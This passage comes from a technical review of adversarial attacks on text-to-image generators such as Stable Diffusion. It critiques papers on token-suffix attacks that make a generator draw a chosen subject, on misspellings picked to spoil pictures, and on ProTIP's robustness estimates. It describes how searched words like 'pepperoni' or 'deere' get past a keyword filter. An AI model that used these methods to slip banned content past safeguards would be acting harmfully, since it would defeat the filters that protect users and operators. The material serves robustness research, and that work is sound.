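where d is the length of the embedding. The search minimises L_match + L_mse.

Zhuang and colleagues used nearly the same vote to find the dimensions that their attack should change, whereas Zhang, Wang and Liu's mask marks the dimensions to preserve. Zhuang and colleagues take the absolute value of the sum, so a dimension counts whether the object raises or lowers it. Zhang, Wang and Liu's printed formula has no absolute value and would leave out every dimension that the dalmatian lowers. This may be a misprint, but if they ran it that way, the extra loss protects only some of the dimensions that represent the dog.

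The next table compares the attacks with and without the extra loss. The last column gives the average rate at which the classifier still recognised the original object.

| Prompt | acc-10 for the style | Original object recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.175 | 0.932 |
| Words replaced, with extra loss | 0.298 | 0.857 |
| Words replaced, without extra loss | 0.545 | 0.684 |
| Five words added, with extra loss | 0.283 | 0.878 |
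| Five words added, without extra loss | 0.665 | 0.714 |

The extra loss preserves the subject but cuts the success of the five-word version by more than half. The reduced score isn't much better than that of ATM, which scored 0.262 with word substitution although it wasn't designed to choose a style. Zhang, Wang and Liu say that the balance between the two goals is crucial, but they sum the losses without a weight for adjusting it. With such a weight, an attacker could look for a compromise between the two versions.

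In some of the successful prompts, the added words describe the style fairly directly. Adding "drawing" produced an animation in one example ("A garbage truck collects waste efficiently on suburban streets drawing") and a sketch in another. Adding "impressionism" produced an oil painting. Many people write prompts this way, with a subject followed by a few style terms. That might also explain why, without the extra loss, adding words worked better than replacing them.

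### Pollo, spitfire and deere

Zhang, Wang and Liu examined why their successful prompts worked. They first observed that when the search can't use the obvious words, it finds indirect ones. "Pollo", Spanish for chicken, produced a rooster. "Spitfire", which can mean a fiery person or a British fighter aircraft of the Second World War, produced a warplane. "Pizz" was close enough to "pizza" to work. "Deere" produced a tractor, because John Deere makes tractors.

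Millière's invented words already suggested that CLIP connects foreign words with pictures, but here a gradient search found "pollo" without anyone having to guess it.

A generator that draws a tractor for "deere" may be interpreting the prompt correctly rather than showing a flaw. A human illustrator who saw "deere" at the end of a request would probably think of a tractor too. The search was looking for the words that CLIP associates most strongly with pictures of tractors, apart from a few banned ones. If CLIP had correctly learned that John Deere makes tractors, we would expect the search to find "deere".

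The second observation also points to understanding. Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP as a text classifier to assign each altered prompt to a category. The attack worked best when CLIP put the prompt in the target category. For those prompts, acc-10 averaged 66.9% over attacks with one to five added words, compared with 21.8% for all altered prompts. But a third of the prompts that CLIP put in the target category failed to produce the target in any of ten pictures, so CLIP's classification doesn't determine what the generator will draw.

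The loss of the original subject is harder to excuse. In "A green mamba slithers silently through the dense jungle spitfire", nine words describe a scene with a snake and one suggests an aircraft. An illustrator might add a plane, or ask why the last word was there, but would hardly leave out the snake. Yang and colleagues require their attack to remove the original object as well as add the target. They call the added words a "cheating suffix" because they often include words related to the target. Yet they say that simply appending the target's name doesn't work, so the suffix must do more than mention the new subject.

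Zhang, Wang and Liu also want the original object to disappear, but their success rate doesn't measure this. A picture of a tractor beside the original object could count as a success if the classifier labeled it "tractor". Counting the pictures that lost the original object would be more informative, as would comparing the results with those from prompts that end in the plain word "tractor".

Words that produce a picture of something else are better evidence of a flaw. Adding "pelican" to a sentence about a nematode in garden soil produced a picture that the classifier labelled a toucan, and "carnation" produced one that it labelled a peony. If the generator really drew a toucan, it misinterpreted a plain English word. But it may have correctly drawn a pelican that the classifier mislabelled.

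The prompts are also easy for a person to spot. "A cannon rests stoically pepperoni the historic battleground" passes the keyword detector because it contains none of the banned words, but a person would see at once that something was wrong with it and might well guess that it was meant to produce a pizza.

### The outline in the first attention map

Third, Zhang, Wang and Liu found that at the first denoising step, when the latent is still pure noise, the map of cross-attention weights from the first block of the denoising network often showed the rough outline of the finished picture.

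They inspected by eye the maps of all successful prompts with one added word. In 83.6% of cases, they could recognise the category of the finished picture from the map. They conclude that the generator is more likely to draw the target when its outline appears in the map.

The percentage doesn't support that conclusion on its own, because it covers only successes. If the outline also appeared in the maps of many failed prompts, it wouldn't predict success. The sample is also small, since an acc-10 of 0.048 over 1,000 pairs means that about 48 object attacks with one added word succeeded. Zhang, Wang and Liu don't mention whether the people looking at the maps already knew the target, which would make a vague shape much easier to recognise.

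Still, the outline could plausibly be set early, because the network forms the large shapes while noise hides most of the picture. Mahajan and colleagues found that the prompt also matters most at this stage. If "spitfire" dominates the first few steps, later steps would have to turn the outline of an aircraft into a snake. Using the altered prompt for the first steps and the clean prompt for the rest would test this.

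### From a swan to a horse and back

Zhang, Wang and Liu average their results over ten targets and 100 sentences, so it is hard to tell which replacements are easy. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues studied this directly in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "A swan swimming in a lake" and "A horse swimming in a lake", and attacked each pair in both directions. The attack adds five tokens to one sentence to make the generator draw what the other describes.

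Their search maximises

score(x) = cos(H(x), H(target)) − cos(H(x), H(source))

where x is the sentence with the added tokens, the source is the original sentence, and H is the text encoder's output at every position, joined into one long list. Shahgir and colleagues thus compare the full output that Stable Diffusion uses, whereas Zhang, Wang and Liu compare CLIP's single embedding.

The search uses gradients to estimate how the score would change if each token in the vocabulary took a given position, rather than optimising continuous embeddings and rounding them. It shortlists the five most promising tokens for each of the five positions, builds 512 new suffixes by picking from these lists at random, and keeps the one with the highest real score. It repeats this 100 times.

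They compared two versions of the search. One changes a single token in each new suffix. The other changes all five at first and gradually lowers the rate to a quarter, because CLIP treats a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The second version succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attacks and the first in 24.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. An attack counts as a success if InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, classifies at least three of five pictures as matching the target sentence. Its classifications matched those of human judges on 86% of a sample of 200 pictures.

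The success rate depended heavily on the direction of the swap. Turning the swan into a horse failed in all ten attempts, but turning the horse into a swan worked in nine out of ten. Replacing a dancing human with a robot succeeded 60% of the time, and the reverse never did. Direction mattered less for some pairs. A man reading in a library became a woman in 70% of attempts, and a woman became a man in 50%. Swapping a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed in both directions.

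Shahgir and colleagues tested three possible explanations. The first was that the attack succeeds more often when the target sentence is the more natural of the two, but the difference in perplexity between the sentences barely correlated with success (r = 0.05). They also measured how often Stable Diffusion draws the target when prompted for it directly, using 64 pictures per sentence. This correlated weakly with success (r = 0.28). Some correlation is expected, because an attack is unlikely to produce a target that the model fails to draw from a direct prompt.

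The best single predictor was what the generator would draw if nobody named a subject. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token, giving a sentence like "A ___ swimming in a lake", and calculated

Δ = distance(target, blank) − distance(source, blank)

A negative value means that the target is closer than the source to the sentence with the blank. The printed formula subtracts cosines instead of distances, which would reverse the sign, but the examples match only the version with distances. With "A ___ swimming in an aquarium", Stable Diffusion is biased towards a turtle. Changing a fish into a turtle worked 90% of the time, but the reverse never worked.

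Δ correlated moderately with success (r = −0.39), accounting for about 15% of the variation. Together, Δ and the generator's ability to draw the target separate the easy swaps from the hard ones fairly well. In the following table, "reliably" means at least 90% of the time. Shahgir and colleagues wrote the first set of 100 pairs by hand and generated the second set of 1,000 automatically from COCO captions.

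| Generator draws the target reliably | Closer to the blank | Success, handmade pairs | Success, COCO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Target | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Yes | Source | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| No | Target | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| No | Source | 4.7% | 8.7% |

The abstract mentions only the range from 60% to below 5%, which comes from the handmade pairs. The lowest figure is based on 19 of them. On the larger set of automatic pairs, the range is narrower, from about 35% to 9%. Shahgir and colleagues blame flaws in that set, where some pairs describe things that look almost the same, such as "Herd of zebras" and "Images of zebras". The order of the four groups differs slightly between the two sets, but the easiest and hardest swaps are the same in both.

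These results support the suspicion that RIATIG's clock came from the words about the tower and not from "cassavas". Similarly, the lake makes it easier for an attacker to produce a swan and harder to produce a horse.

### Prompts that name both subjects

The suffixes in these experiments often contain a word for the target subject. The one that turned the human into a robot contained "robot", and the one that turned a plane into a hot air balloon contained "balloon". The two tokens "chained porsche" were enough to turn a red panda into a car. Shahgir and colleagues found that banning the target word didn't reduce the success rate. The search instead found a synonym, such as "chateau" for "castle", or split the word into pieces, such as "cast le".

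So in many cases the generator received a prompt that named two subjects and drew only one. Stable Diffusion is known to struggle to draw several objects from one prompt (the survey by Zhang and colleagues cites *Attend-and-Excite* for this). The asymmetry may then largely reflect which of the two subjects the generator is more likely to draw, given the rest of the sentence. The other tokens in the suffix could help by weakening the original subject's effect on the image, which would fit Yang and colleagues' remark that the target's name alone doesn't work.

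Another test by Shahgir and colleagues supports this reading. They restricted the search to tokens for single keyboard characters, like those in Zhuang and colleagues' attack. The search could still remove things, such as the flower under a bee, but it couldn't replace the flower with a leaf. They suspect that such characters can disturb CLIP's embedding but can't add information to it. Targeted attacks seem to need words related to the target. If they worked by exploiting some obscure fault in the encoder, one might expect meaningless characters to work at least occasionally.

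The attack almost never succeeded in changing a colour. Every attempt to turn a red car into a blue one failed, and Shahgir and colleagues also list swapping a white swan and a black one as difficult. Other adjectives were easier, and the attack could swap a roaring lion and a sleeping lion in at least one direction. Shahgir and colleagues do not explain why colours were harder. Perhaps a second noun can take over the whole picture, whereas a second colour has to apply to a car that the prompt already calls red.

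The papers disagree about whether such suffixes work on other generators. Shahgir and colleagues found that suffixes made for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1 didn't work on the other version or on DALL-E 3. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 50.4% on 2.1 with suffixes made on 1.4. They allow only whole English words, which two encoders may represent similarly more often than they do fragments. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the failure between 1.4 and 2.1 to training data, arguing that the two text encoders have the same architecture and size. But the encoder in 2.1 is from a larger version of CLIP, so size could also play a part.

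Newer results suggest that at least some prompts work on more than one generator. In *RT2I-Bench*, Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026) collected 1,439 prompts that make a wide range of generators draw pictures that either don't match the prompt or show a target the attacker chose. The most effective attacks they tested succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the generators.

### Losing the subject without choosing another

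ATM shows how much easier the task becomes when any wrong picture counts as a success. This white-box attack follows gradients through the generator and an image classifier, looking for prompt changes that make the classifier stop recognising the original subject. For each position it may change, it learns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Gumbel-softmax replaces the random choice of a token with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. ATM then samples real prompts from the learned probabilities.

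Du and colleagues report that their search succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. Random changes succeeded on 79.2% of the short prompts, so the search added only about 12 percentage points there. On long prompts, random changes succeeded 41.4% of the time, and the search nearly doubled that. A longer prompt probably gives the generator more information about the scene, so random changes are less likely to replace the subject.

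The same method, ATM, reached only 4.8% when Zhang, Wang and Liu used it to produce chosen objects, partly because it has to learn probabilities for 49,407 tokens at each position. Even with their loss function, ATM's prompts had an average similarity of 0.202 to the reference pictures with added words, compared with 0.318 for their own method.

Du and colleagues describe four patterns in the successful prompts:

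- Some objects take shape faster than others during denoising. If the added object forms first, it can occupy the place where the original subject would have appeared.
- Two objects with similar coarse features, such as their overall outline, can blend into each other.
- Some words have several meanings, and an added word can tip the generator towards the wrong one, as "baseball" might do with "bat".
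- The position of a word in the prompt can affect whether its object appears at all.

The first pattern fits the outlines that Zhang, Wang and Liu saw in the earliest attention maps. None of the four patterns requires a strange string of characters, so an ordinary user who asks for two things at once could trigger them by accident.

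## Misspellings chosen to do the most damage

Ordinary users also spoil pictures by mistyping prompts. Gao and colleagues built an untargeted black-box attack from such mistakes. They argue that earlier attackers changed prompts in ways no real user would, so they allow only errors people can make and search for the ones that change the pictures most.

### Typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes

Each of the three misspelt versions of the red-ball sentence illustrates one kind of error. Typos come from seven operations on single characters. Applied to "green", the operations could give "gren" (delete), "grefen" (insert), "grewn" (replace), "geren" (swap two neighbours), "gr een" (add a space), "grEen" (change the case) and "greeen" (repeat). Each result is one edit from the correct word, except the swap, which counts as two.

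The look-alikes in the example are "rêd" and "0n". An error by sound keeps the pronunciation, as in "read" for "red".

Changing the case of letters doesn't affect the picture Stable Diffusion draws. CLIP's tokeniser converts the prompt to lower case before splitting it, so "grEen" and "green" give the same tokens. The capitals in "SKY" also have no effect, so "read" is the only error in the sentence with sound-based errors that can change the picture.

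In their survey, Zhang and colleagues raise a more general objection. The attack misspells the words that matter most, such as "astronaut" and "horse", and they question whether the picture should be expected to stay the same when those words change. They recommend subtler errors, such as 0 for O or a repeated letter, in less important words.

The objection seems too strict for most typos. Anyone who reads "a rde ball" knows the writer wanted a red ball, so a generator that draws a green one has failed. The objection works better against "read ball", which replaces one English word with another. The red-ball examples already include the kinds of errors the survey recommends ("0n" and "skky"), so the disagreement is mostly about which words an attacker may change, and accidental typos can fall on important words too.

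### Fifteen pictures against fifteen

A different seed can change the picture even when the prompt stays the same, so Gao and colleagues generated 15 pictures from the original prompt and 15 from the altered one, then compared the two groups. Struppek and colleagues used the same seed for both prompts, which avoids this variation, but their result holds only for that seed.

They try several measures of the difference. One is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the survey by Zhang and colleagues writes out in full. In words and symbols, it is

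MMD = avg k(x, x) + avg k(x′, x′) − 2 · avg k(x, x′)

The pictures x come from the original prompt and x′ from the misspelt one. The kernel k scores how similar two pictures are, and each average covers all pairs. Suppose two pictures from the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.9. If pictures from different prompts are just as similar, MMD is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.8 = 0. If the similarity between the two groups falls to 0.6, MMD rises to 0.6. The first term is the same for every misspelling, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

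In practice, MMD never quite reaches zero, because the first two averages include the comparison of each picture with itself. With 15 pictures, these self-comparisons make up 15 of the 225 pairs. If a picture's similarity to itself is 1 and to any other picture is s, a harmless misspelling still scores 2(1 − s)/15, or about 0.013 when s is 0.9. This small error favours misspellings that make the pictures more varied.

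A bigger problem is that MMD does not measure whether the image still matches the prompt. A misspelling that turned a photograph of a red ball into a cartoon of a red ball could score well, even though the image would still show a red ball.

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over pictures x from c′ of [log p(x | c′) − log p(x | c)]

As before, c is the original prompt and c′ is the altered one. KL is large when the misspelt prompt produces pictures that the original would rarely produce. Gao and colleagues approximate it in two ways, one of which, D_CLIP, uses CLIP similarity.

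An attacker who uses CLIP similarity S in place of log p(x | c) should look for the misspelling that maximises

−avg S(x′, c)

because a successful attack makes the pictures match the original prompt less well. The printed formula for D_CLIP rewards similarity instead. Taken literally, it would make the search prefer the least harmful misspelling, so it is presumably a misprint.

Gao and colleagues also use a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two groups could have come from the same distribution. In its simplest form, each picture has a single score. With means m and m′ and variances v and v′ for the two groups, the test statistic is

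t = (m′ − m) / √((v + v′) / 15)

A test on picture embeddings extends this idea to many numbers per picture. Dividing the shift in the average by how much the pictures vary is useful because some prompts give much more varied pictures than others, and the same shift is better evidence of damage when the pictures from each prompt are nearly alike.

### A greedy search with five tries per word

The search changes one word at a time:

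1. Generate 15 pictures from the original prompt.
2. Delete one word, generate 15 pictures from what is left, and measure how far they are from the originals. Repeat this for every word, and rank the words by the result.
3. Make five misspellings of the top word and generate 15 pictures from each.
4. Keep the misspelling that moves the pictures furthest.
5. Go on to the next word in the ranking, as long as the prompt stays within the allowed edit distance.

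The red-ball sentence has ten words, so the first two steps take 11 sets of pictures. Each word the search then misspells takes five more sets. An attack on two words therefore needs 21 sets, or 315 pictures, and 100 such attacks need 31,500. Gao and colleagues report about three GPU-days (three days on one graphics processor) for each setting, which would be roughly eight seconds per picture.

Their query counts look too low for this procedure. With MMD, the average number of queries exceeds the average prompt length by less than five. But ranking the words takes one query per word, and testing even one word should take another five. Perhaps the search sometimes stopped before it had tried all five, or they counted queries in some other way.

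There are about 280 ways to misspell "green" by inserting, deleting or replacing one lower-case letter or by swapping two letters, but the search tries only five. It picks the most harmful of those five, so another misspelling could do a good deal more damage.

Deleting a word is also an unreliable test of how much harm misspelling it would do. The test finds words that carry meaning, but it can miss words that do harm only when changed. Deleting "A" from "A city in bright sunshine" still leaves a description of a sunny city, so "A" would probably rank near the bottom. Yet Struppek and colleagues made the generator draw Greek architecture by changing that letter.

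### What the tests on Stable Diffusion found

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on four sets of 100 prompts. Three sets came from DiffusionDB, LAION-COCO (a large collection of captions) and the SBU corpus (captions of photographs on the web). ChatGPT wrote the fourth. On the ChatGPT prompts, typos lowered the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original prompt from 27.61 to 23.21, where 100 would be a perfect match.

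This is a fall of 16%. The genetic algorithm of Zhuang and colleagues lowered the score for its own set of ChatGPT prompts from 27.7 to 20.3 on the same scale, but it did so by adding strings like "C63RR". By this measure, typos that a person might overlook did more than half as much damage, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts.

An average can't tell us whether every picture got slightly worse or some lost their subject completely. Gao and colleagues therefore also asked people to look at the pictures. For each prompt, annotators count how many pictures from the original prompt match its description (N₁) and how many from the misspelt prompt still match that description (N₂). The attack succeeds if N₁ − N₂ is greater than 1. If N₂ − N₁ is greater than 1, the misspelling made the pictures better, and the prompt drops out of the calculation. The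 success rate is

N_c / (N_total − N_u)

where N_c is the number of successes, N_total the number of prompts, and N_u the number that dropped out.

This is a generous way to count. If 14 pictures matched before and 12 match afterwards, the attack counts as a success, although most users would still get what they asked for. Dropping the prompts that improved also raises the rate. If 70 of 100 prompts get worse, 20 stay about the same and 10 get better, the formula gives 70/90, or 78%, instead of 70%.

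Chance can also raise the success rate. If a misspelling has no effect on prompts that produce a correct picture half the time, and each version generates 15 pictures, the misspelt prompt will do worse by at least two pictures in 29% of cases and better by at least two in another 29%. The formula removes the second group, so an attack with no effect gets a success rate of 0.29/0.71, or 41%. Chance adds almost nothing for prompts that Stable Diffusion almost always gets right, so the reported rates are hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the original prompts were.

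Gao and colleagues say that the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time by human judgement, but this isn't true of all their results, since their table for MMD goes down to 70.09%. The difference is small, and even the lower figure is well above what chance alone would give in the example above.

The two kinds of measurement also gave conflicting results for the DiffusionDB prompts, which had the largest fall in CLIP similarity but the lowest attack success rate according to human judges. Many of these prompts include style terms, so a misspelling might damage the style, lowering the CLIP score, while leaving the subject recognisable to the annotators. The counting rule may also explain the difference. If only one picture matched a complicated prompt before the misspelling, the attack can't succeed on it, because N₁ − N₂ can't exceed 1.

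According to the abstract, the method is effective against "popular" text-to-image diffusion models, but these results are all for Stable Diffusion, and DALL-E 2 appears only as a case study. A proper test on a commercial service would have been expensive, because each attack takes several hundred pictures. The examples show that misspellings can make DALL-E 2 draw the wrong picture too, but we can't get a success rate from them.

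### Is the text encoder to blame?

Zhuang and colleagues had traced the weakness to the text encoder. Gao and colleagues conclude that their attack doesn't work solely through the encoder. They base this on a comparison with an attack on the encoder alone, using the slopes of lines fitted to show how damage to the pictures varies with change in the text. If the attack on the whole generator exploited only the encoder, one would expect the two attacks to behave similarly.

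The slopes range from 0.21 to 0.46, but the paper is inconsistent about which end of this range belongs to the encoder attack. It describes that attack's slope as the steepest in one place and the flattest in another. It also gives the largest gap between slopes as 0.15, although 0.46 and 0.21 differ by 0.25. Readers therefore cannot tell which attack did more damage for the same change in the text, and the conclusion depends on that.

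Consistent numbers would not have settled the question either, because a misspelling can reach the denoising network only through the encoder's output. An encoder that corrected every misspelling would therefore prevent all of the harm.

A difference in slope could show the narrower point that a search guided by pictures finds misspellings that a search guided by the encoder misses. Some changes in the encoder's output probably affect the picture more than others of the same size, and we can tell which only by looking at the pictures. But the difference could also arise inside the encoder, because an attack that uses only CLIP's single embedding can miss damage elsewhere in the encoder's output.

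One could test the denoising network more directly by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the encoder's output. The test would measure how far a typo moves that output, move the original output the same distance in random directions, and compare the resulting pictures. If the random changes did as much harm as the typo, the denoising network would be sensitive to almost any error in its input. If they did much less, the typo must have moved the output in a particularly harmful direction.

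Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept the denoising network of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, but replaced its two text encoders with versions trained to resist changed characters. Under attack, the pictures then matched their captions significantly better, even when the attacker could change only one character. The attack chose its edits using only the encoders, so it wasn't designed to find misspellings that exploit the denoising network. Still, replacing the encoders removed some of the harm without changing that network, which is stronger evidence than the comparison of slopes.

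Later papers mostly omit this qualification. *ProTIP* (2024), a method for estimating how often random changes to a prompt spoil the picture, cites experiments with typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes as exposing "weak text encoders". That is a simpler claim than Gao and colleagues made. On the evidence so far, though, the encoder is the better place to look for a fix, whether or not the denoising network could be made more robust.

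### Realistic errors and likely errors

The paper's title refers to "real-world attacks", and its abstract describes the errors as realistic ones that humans can make. The individual operations are realistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four basic kinds of typo and their usual causes. People hit a neighbouring key instead of the right one (replacement) or along with it (insertion), leave a letter out (deletion), or type two letters in the wrong order because their hands are out of step (transposition, or a swap).

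All seven operations fit into these four groups, since a space or a repeated letter is an insertion and a change of case is a replacement. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) gives the frequency of each group among about 196,000 errors. The last column of this table shows what each group's share would be if all seven operations were equally common.

| Kind of typo | Share of collected errors | Share with seven equal operations |
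|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 38.8% | 28.6% |
| Insertion | 32.7% | 42.9% |
| Deletion | 17.7% | 14.3% |
| Swap | 10.8% | 14.3% |

The two mixtures are fairly similar, so the rules would imitate the kinds of mistake people make reasonably well, though they are less convincing in the details. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) counts errors in 39,171 pairs of mistyped and correct words from Twitter and finds relatively few swaps and repeated letters. The two typos in the red-ball sentence are a swap ("rde") and a repeated letter ("skky").

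It also matters which wrong letter appears. According to *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, people tend to replace a letter with one nearby on the keyboard or one that sounds similar. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) warns against relying on the keyboard alone, because letters from distant keys turn up too often to ignore. An unlikely-looking replacement may therefore be realistic, but real replacements still follow patterns that a random choice of letter would miss.

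The look-alikes are harder to defend as accidents. "0n" is a believable typo on a full keyboard, where the zero is just above the o. Few people type "rêd" by accident, because the ê takes a special key combination or a symbol menu on a standard English keyboard, so someone who types it probably meant to. Such a character could also enter a prompt by accident in copied text, rather than through a typing slip.

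Real prompts are also likely to contain fewer errors than the example. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) had about 169,000 volunteers copy 15 English sentences each. The errors left in the finished text, measured as edit distance divided by text length, averaged 1.17%, and 90% of the volunteers stayed below 2.66%. The red-ball sentence has 42 characters, so an average typist would leave about half an edit in it. The version with "rde" and "skky" has three edits, or 7.1%.

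The comparison is imperfect because these volunteers came from a website for people who wanted to test or improve their typing, and they knew that somebody was measuring their accuracy. Someone typing a prompt in a hurry may be more careless. Copying a sentence also hides the errors people make when they don't know how to spell a word, since the correct spelling is on the screen. Sound-alikes are meant to imitate those errors. On the other hand, Dhakal and colleagues found that people corrected most of their mistakes, as users of an image generator can.

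Even if every error in the attack were common, the result would be unusual, because the search selects both the word and the misspelling. If "ball" ranks first, a slip equally likely to hit any letter would fall on it about 12% of the time, since it has 4 of the sentence's 33 letters. The slip would also have to produce the one misspelling that did more harm than the other four. An attack on two words requires this to happen twice in one sentence.

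As a baseline, Gao and colleagues also applied the same kinds of error at random, without the search, and these did less damage than the selected errors. Both sets follow the same rules, so the extra damage comes from the selection. "Realistic" therefore describes the form of each error and doesn't cover how likely anyone is to make it.

The attack is still useful, because a system that fails on a believable misspelling has a fault, and a worst-case search is a good way to find it. But *ProTIP* distinguishes robustness to the most harmful change an attacker can find from probabilistic robustness, which concerns changes that occur at random. A particular misspelling may be very rare while harmful misspellings as a group are common, because there are so many of them. A success rate of 70% or 75% for the selected errors doesn't measure how often an ordinary typo will make the generator draw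 something other than the red ball.

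## How often random typos change the picture

Gao and colleagues compared random errors with selected ones by raising the share of misspelt words in steps of 10%. On the ChatGPT prompts, when fewer than half of the words had errors, the better versions of the search lowered CLIP similarity more than twice as fast as random typos and look-alikes did. On the SBU captions, even random errors in every word did less damage than the search.

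These are averages, so they don't show what share of random typos do any harm. *ProTIP* estimates that share for one prompt at a time.

### From the worst typo to the typical one

Once a worst-case test finds a harmful typo, it can't tell whether that typo is a rare exception or half of all typos would do the same. *ProTIP* therefore defines the probabilistic robustness of a prompt x as

R(x) = Σ I(x′) · Pr(x′), over all x′ with sim(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ

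Here x′ is a misspelt version of the prompt, and Pr(x′) is the chance that a random process produces it. I(x′) is 1 if the generator's pictures keep the same distribution and 0 if they don't. A robustness of 0.8 means that 80% of random typos leave that distribution unchanged.

In the experiments, the random process misspells 10% or 20% of the words. For "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass", 10% is about one word. The program picks one of five operations at random: inserting a letter ("daog"), replacing one with any other ("rad" for "red"), swapping two ("garss"), deleting one ("bll"), or replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard ("whote").

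The condition under the sum is meant to exclude typos that change the meaning, such as "red bell". T is CLIP's text encoder and γ is a threshold, so a typo counts only if its embedding stays close to the original's. This is circular, because the text encoder is the part that seems to handle typos badly. If it handles "bll" badly, the embedding may move so far that the program discards the typo before drawing a picture, even though a reader would understand it. The estimates may therefore overstate how robust the generators are.

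The definition is also too strict if taken literally. Almost any change to the tokens alters the distribution of pictures a little, so every prompt would have a robustness near zero. In practice, a change counts only if a statistical test detects it, and the test reliably detects only changes above a certain size.

### Testing a single typo

Both the typo and the seeds are random. To account for the seeds, the program generates several pictures from each prompt and scores each picture as 100 times its CLIP similarity to the original prompt. It then tests whether the misspelt prompt's scores are lower. The simplest version is the two-sample test described earlier, with the sign reversed so that a larger statistic, z, means a larger drop in the average score.

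Most typos don't need many pictures, so the program checks the result up to five times and stops as soon as it is clear. The appendix to *ProTIP* gives these limits, rounded here:

| Pictures per prompt | Harmful if z is above | Harmless if z is below |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.18 | −0.15 |
| 24 | 2.14 | 0.51 |
| 35 | 2.11 | 1.03 |
| 47 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 59 | 2.07 | 2.07 |

A single test at the 5% level would need a z of only about 1.65. The limits are higher here because any of the five checks could produce a false alarm by chance.

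As an invented example, suppose each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 2. After 12 pictures each, the red-ball sentence averages 27.5 and the version with "skky" averages 26.0, so z is 1.84 and the program continues. After 24 pictures each, the averages are 27.4 and 26.0, so z is 2.42 and the program counts the typo as harmful. With "gren" for "green", the first 12 pictures average 27.7, which is higher than the original's 27.5, so the program stops and counts the typo as harmless.

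The test flags a harmless typo as harmful at most 5% of the time. It detects only 70% of typos that lower the average score by half a standard deviation, which is one point in the example. But a user may not notice a one-point drop. A "harmful" typo is one with a detectable effect on the score, so the image may still show the dog with its red ball.

*Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that slight changes to finished pictures moved the score by 0.74 on average and by as much as 7.30. Averaging over many pictures reduces this noise but can't correct a consistent bias in CLIP.

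### How many typos are enough

The program can't test every possible typo, so it also needs a margin of error for the share that it finds harmless. *ProTIP* uses an adaptive form of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. After n typos, the margin is

ε = √([0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ) / 1.8] / n)

where σ is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. The prompt passes once the observed share minus ε reaches a target, which is 0.8 in the experiments. If it hasn't passed when the budget runs out, it fails.

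Suppose that 90 of the first 100 typos are harmless. At 95% confidence the margin ε is 0.24, so the program can guarantee a robustness of only 0.66 and has to test more typos. If the share is still 90% after 600 typos, ε is 0.10 and the prompt just passes. The ordinary Hoeffding bound would give a margin of 0.14 after 100 typos, but it requires the tester to fix the number of typos in advance. The adaptive bound has a wider margin but allows a decision after any typo.

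The published results don't fit this formula. One prompt passed after 78 typos and another after 70 to 100, depending on the confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality uses natural logarithms, which make ε more than 0.22 after 78 typos at any confidence level. The guaranteed robustness would then be below 0.78 even if every typo had been harmless, so the prompt could not have passed. With base-10 logarithms, ε would be 0.18 at 95% confidence and the prompt could pass. The derivatives in the appendix also contain the factor ln 10, which comes from differentiating base-10 logarithms. The researchers therefore appear to have used the wrong base, and the stated confidence levels don't hold for these early passes. The observed shares of harmful typos don't depend on the formula.

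The bound also assumes that the verdicts on different typos are independent. If the program compares every typo with the same set of original pictures, an unusually bad set will make all the typos look better. For one example prompt, the program cleared 246 of 400 typos (62%) at the first check, whereas the design predicts 44% even when no typo does any harm. A bad set of originals may explain the difference, or some of the typos may really have improved the pictures.

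### About three typos in ten

The experiments used captions from COCO and three generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL. The example prompt was more robust than most, with 347 of its 400 typos (87%) harmless. *ProTIP* also gives the average number of typos that the test settled before the last check, over 36 prompts. If each prompt again had 400 typos, we can calculate a range for the average robustness, because the unsettled typos could have been harmless or harmful.

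| Generator | Words misspelt | Harmful | Harmless | Unsettled | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10% | 103 | 266 | 31 | 67–74% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20% | 163 | 206 | 31 | 52–59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10% | 108 | 254 | 38 | 64–73% |
| SDXL Turbo | 10% | 112 | 262 | 26 | 66–72% |

With one word in ten misspelt, roughly three attempts in ten had a detectable effect. False alarms can explain only a small part of this. With one word in five misspelt, the share rose to between 41% and 48%. Results were similar across the three generators and varied much more between prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test found an average of 47 typos harmful at the first check, with a standard deviation of 32.

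These estimates take a lot of computation. Based on the same counts, the average typo needed about 25 pictures, so 400 typos needed about 10,000. At roughly eight seconds per picture, the rate in Gao and colleagues' experiments, one graphics card would need most of a day for a single prompt. Early stopping reduced the number of pictures by about a third compared with an ordinary test of the same power, which would need about 38 per typo. The reduction is more than half compared with always drawing 59, but that comparison is less fair.

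### Do people make these typos?

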